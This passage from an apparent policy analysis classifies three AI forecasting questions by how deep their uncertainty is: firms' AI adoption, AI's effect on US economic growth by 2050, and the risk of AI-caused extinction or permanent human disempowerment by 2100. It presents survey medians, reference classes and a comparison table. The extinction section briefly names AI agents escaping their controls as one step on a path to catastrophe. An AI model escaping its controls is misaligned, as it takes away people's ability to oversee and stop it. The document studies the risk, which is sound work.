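| Computing | The boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year to productivity growth | 2.4% |
| Industrial revolution, counted in points | Growth in output per person rose from about 0.1% to 1% a year | 2.6% |
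| Industrial revolution, counted as a multiple | The same change was a tenfold increase | 17% |

The last two rows use the same history but give very different answers, because the record doesn't show whether AI should add a fixed amount to growth or multiply it. The other rows involve similar choices. Someone who counts from the first AI programs of the 1950s instead of recent chatbots would say that AI's 40-year wait ended long ago. Computing might also be a poor comparison, because computers have always needed people to decide what to do with them.

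The pension office can tolerate this disagreement, because three of the four results are well below 3.5% and the fourth requires a tenfold increase that few of the survey's forecasters seem to expect. The legislature can't, because it is worried about that fourth result. The fourth sign is therefore present for the legislature and weak for the pension office.

### Productivity statistics as a proxy

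Productivity statistics appear every year, but they can't settle the longer-run question soon enough to serve as the near-term proxy. If AI raised productivity growth by a full point for several years, people who expect 0.07 points would have to reconsider. In the table of values for φ, however, the five curves put growth in 2030 between 2.4% and 2.8%, and ordinary recessions and later data revisions could easily hide differences that small. By 2050, the same curves range from 1.9% to 18%.

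This evidence can be slow to appear. Computers spread through offices for years without any visible effect on productivity. Economists resolved the puzzle in the late 1990s, after the government had improved its statistics and Americans had begun making and using computers much faster. A disappointing productivity figure in 2028 could likewise mean that AI does little, that firms are still learning to use it, or that the statistics miss some of its effects.

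Surveys of firms may give earlier evidence. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Economists can check that forecast around 2029, but an executive's guess about a firm's productivity isn't a measurement. Firms' reasons for using AI are no better a guide. TechInformed reports that, in the study by Highfill and Samuels, early adopters' reasons did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

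The unemployment rate would be a worse measure, because an analyst who watched only that rate could miss people who had stopped looking for work. In another Kent Clark Center poll, Erik Hurst wrote that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered the share of people in the labour force instead of raising unemployment.

### Reporting the intermediate case

The growth question is an intermediate case. Forecasters broadly agree about the next few years and about the middle of the range in 2050, but they share no model of what very capable AI would do. The pension office would throw away a usable forecast if it called the whole question deeply uncertain, and the legislature would treat a dispute about explosive growth as ordinary forecasting error if it called the question well characterised.

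It is better to report the agreed and disputed parts separately, for example: "Groups of forecasters expect growth to average about 2.5% a year in 2025–2029 and between 2.5% and 3% in 2045–2049. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, their median forecasts for the later period range from 3.5% to 5.3%. There is no agreed model or probability for growth above 8%."

Every group's overall median in this report is below 3.5%, so the pension office shouldn't budget for that figure. The legislature should treat its part of the question as deeply uncertain and look for a robust option, such as a law that creates the fund now but collects money only if growth passes a set level. Neither body has to decide whether "growth by 2050" as a whole is deeply uncertain.

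The question is partly well characterised and partly deep. Economists, AI experts and superforecasters gave similar medians, which is rare for a question about AI. But they may agree partly because they thought rapid progress unlikely, and the survey closed before the mathematical results that AI systems produced later in 2026. The uncertainty is deep in the rapid scenario, because no one has a tested model of an economy that runs mostly on machines, but the pension office doesn't need such a model while forecasters think that scenario unlikely.

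Repeating the survey could change the classification in either direction. If the groups came to expect rapid progress and their overall forecasts spread out, the whole question would become deeply uncertain. If they came to expect rapid progress and their forecasts for that scenario converged, perhaps because one model had correctly predicted several years of productivity data, the question would become well characterised. The researchers could also test the third sign, for example by asking a random half of participants for the size of the economy in 2050 instead of its growth rate.

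### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, by the end of 2100. Most of the evidence comes from the earlier tests. In 2023, the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. After eight weeks of debate, the median was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among people concerned about AI, and the best near-term question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them. The public's median was 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The best-known formal models forecast when AI will reach certain abilities but don't cover this outcome, so there is little to compare for the second sign.

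This question lies in deep uncertainty. Several of the signs may share a cause, but the lasting disagreement nearly meets the definition by itself.

The best argument against the verdict is that the studies asked about different outcomes. A single definition would remove part of the spread but probably not most of it, since the two camps also disagreed widely when asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity. The evidence on wording is weaker, because it comes only from the public.

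The verdict would change if both camps named an event in advance and then moved to the same side of a decision threshold after it happened. It could also change if researchers split the path to catastrophe into steps and found records for enough of them, such as how often AI agents escape their controls and how often people stop them in time.

Officials don't always have to wait for such a change. A $1 billion programme that removed the risk of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth its cost whether the chance of that disaster was 0.12% or 20%. Some sceptics gave estimates far below 0.12%, though, and by those estimates the programme wouldn't be worth its cost.

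### The results side by side

| Sign | Firms reporting AI use, end of 2027 | AI and US growth by 2050 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, lasting disagreement | Not found; the higher figures measure something else | Partly present; medians are close, but people disagree about the effects of very capable AI | Present |
| Conflicting models | Absent; five simple methods give 31–39% | Present; results run from 0.07 points a year to explosive growth | Untested; few models reach this outcome |
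| Answers that change with the wording | Absent once the definition is fixed | Untested | Present among the public; untested for researchers |
| No agreed reference class | Absent; firms' six-month forecasts have a record | Present for growth above 8%, weak for the pension decision | Present |
| No near-term proxy | Absent; results arrive every two weeks | Partly present; statistics can test modest effects but not explosive growth | Present |
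| Classification | Well characterised | Intermediate; report the agreed and disputed parts separately | Deep |
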